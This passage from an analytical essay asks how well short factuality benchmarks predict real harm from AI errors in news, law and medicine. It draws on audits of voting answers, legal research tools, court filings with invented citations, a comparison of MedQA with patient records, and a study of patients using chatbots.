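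An October 2026 audit of questions about voting is more useful for assessing harm, because it also counts the most serious errors. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven AI products on popular Google searches, typed exactly as users phrase them. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact. Fewer than half of these, 5.9% of all answers, could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

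One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. At about the same time, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, so a voter who chose a chatbot by that score might have chosen the worst of the three. The model's 22% error rate on the same test, over four times that of Gemini 4 Carbon, would have been a better warning. This comparison is uncertain because Gardner's announcement names products rather than models, and the Claude that answered the voting questions may not have been Fable 5.1.

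An error rate also doesn't show whether people would do better without the chatbot. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were better than the search engines at challenging the false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) adds that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Most other news audits don't include such a comparison.

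### Legal research tools

In the best-known audit in law, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put 202 questions to commercial legal research tools in 2024 and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, on 43%. Searching real case law evidently helped, but the results didn't support some vendors' claims that they had eliminated invented citations or hallucinations. The products have since changed, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest.

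A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also had a hallucination rate of 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. It answered about 20% accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Among the complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

These rates can't be compared with SimpleQA scores from the same date, because SimpleQA didn't exist when the researchers ran their tests. A closed-book score would also measure only the underlying model, so two products built on the same model would share that score even if one searched case law much better.

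A newer study gave more favourable results, though it measured something different. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three specialist legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 research questions. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The score combines accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so a score of 78% doesn't mean that 22% of answers were wrong. The comparison did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, which sell the tools in the Stanford audit. But on HalluHard's harder legal questions, about a third of claims failed even with search.

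### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with invented or false material produced by AI. The database had more than 500 entries by late 2025.

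Lists of court filings with invented citations are collections of case reports. They show that the harm happens and describe its consequences for clients and lawyers, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with the help of AI. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew tenfold while the share with invented citations fell by half, a list would grow five times as fast even though each filing was less likely to contain one. A list may also grow faster because judges and opposing lawyers have started checking citations more carefully.

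The lists also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can search for a cited case and find that it doesn't exist, but must read a real case to notice that a brief misstates it. If better search mainly removes invented references, as it did on HalluHard, the lists could get shorter while many of the harder-to-spot errors remain.

### From exam questions to patient records

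In medicine, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared the benchmark MedQA directly with real cases in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Each describes a patient and asks, for example, for the diagnosis. Like SimpleQA's, its questions are short and have one correct answer, but they test reasoning as well as recall. The researchers matched each question to ten patient records from a large academic hospital. If the correct answer was a certain drug, for instance, they looked for doctors' notes in which that drug appeared in the assessment and plan.

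Alaa and colleagues then calculated α, the probability that a model gets a real case right given that it answered the matched exam question correctly. If the benchmark predicted perfectly, α would be close to 1. It ranged from .29 to .56, and they concluded that α offered little improvement over each model's overall accuracy on real cases.

There is a mathematical reason for α to be close to overall accuracy. Write *a* for the share of exam questions a model gets right, *R* for its accuracy on real cases, and β for its accuracy on real cases when it got the matched question wrong. Then

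$$R=a\,\alpha+(1-a)\,\beta\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \alpha-R=(1-a)(\alpha-\beta)$$

When a model gets most exam questions right, *a* is large and *R* consists mostly of α, so *R* and α must be close. Comparing α with β is a fairer test. The β values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published figures.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | After a right answer (α) | After a wrong answer (β) |
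|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | .75 | .36 | .45 | .09 |
| GPT-4 | .71 | .28 | .29 | .26 |
| JSL MedLlama | .61 | .37 | .49 | .18 |
| Chimera Llama | .60 | .45 | .48 | .41 |
| Biomerge | .57 | .36 | .49 | .19 |
| Llama 3 | .54 | .48 | .56 | .39 |
| Orpomed | .49 | .24 | .38 | .11 |

For PMY MedLlama, α is only .09 above overall accuracy, but the model was about five times as likely to answer a real case correctly if it had answered the exam question correctly. For GPT-4, whether the exam answer was correct made almost no difference. The conclusion that exam answers hardly predict performance on similar real cases therefore fits GPT-4 and Chimera Llama, but it understates how well they predict it for most of the other models.

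MedQA was much worse at ranking the models. Across the seven models, accuracy on the exam and on real cases correlates at −.06, with a 95% interval from −.78 to .73. GPT-4 came second on the exam and second to last on real cases, partly because it often didn't answer them. Without GPT-4, the correlation is .18. So a benchmark can help predict which cases one model will get right without helping a hospital choose between models.

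Real cases were harder for every model. They offer no list of possible answers, and doctors' notes contain many details irrelevant to the decision. Matching on the answer alone may also pair an exam question with a patient whose illness looks quite different, and a better match might raise α. All of these models are now old, and the results don't show how 2026 models would do.

### When patients use the model

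Even a model that diagnoses well may not help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about someone with symptoms, and participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance.

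| | Model alone (average) | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

Participants given a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The transcripts suggest this was mainly because participants often left out symptoms the model needed, and when the model mentioned a relevant condition, they often left it out of their answer.

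Neither standard medical exam questions nor patients simulated by another language model predicted these failures. HealthBench would also miss the second failure, because its grader can approve a reply that the user goes on to misunderstand. The participants were acting out scenarios, so real patients might have tried harder or described their symptoms better. The models were also old by the time the study appeared in a journal, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions.

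### Which errors users would catch

An error does most of its harm when nobody notices it, and the chance of noticing differs between the three fields.

| Field | Common error | Possible cost | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Outdated fact, or a source that doesn't support the claim | A missed voting deadline, or damage to a broadcaster's reputation | Seldom, unless they open the source |
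| Law | Real case that doesn't support the argument, or an invented one | A lost argument or a fine | Often for an invented case, if the lawyer looks it up |
| Medicine | Missed condition or wrong advice on urgency | Delayed treatment | Rarely, since the patient lacks the knowledge to check |

In news, checking an AI answer is easy but uncommon. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, and opposing counsel has good reason to check them too. A patient at home usually has no such duty and no opponent checking the answer, although a doctor using the same model might catch the mistake.

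A system that makes more errors can therefore be safer. Suppose that one legal tool makes errors in 5% of its answers, and lawyers catch 80% of them because most are invented cases. A second tool makes errors in 2% of its answers, but lawyers catch only 10% of them because most are subtle misreadings. The first leaves uncaught errors in 1% of its answers and the second in 1.8%. SimpleQA scores all wrong answers the same, so its results don't reflect this difference.

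### Could one validity figure cover all three fields?

A single correlation between a short factuality test and "errors" would be misleading even within journalism. Across the four assistants in the EBU study, the rates of sourcing problems and factual errors correlate at −.74. If a test correlated .80 with the factual errors, its correlation with the sourcing problems could be no higher than

$$(.80)(-.74)+\sqrt{(1-.80^2)(1-.74^2)}=-.19$$

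The better this test predicted which assistants made false statements, the worse it would predict which ones cited faulty sources. The calculation covers only four assistants, and Gemini accounts for most of the negative correlation, but the result shows why researchers need to state which kind of error a validity figure covers.

How well a test predicts errors in a field also depends on who uses the answers. Suppose a test correlates .80 with errors in models' answers, and those errors correlate .90 with the mistakes that remain in lawyers' work but only .30 with the mistakes patients make. If the test has no other connection to either outcome, it would correlate .72 with the lawyers' mistakes and .24 with the patients'. An average of .48 would be wrong for both groups. Validity generalization would require at least several studies within each field, and none of the audits so far has correlated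 a short factuality test with its error counts.
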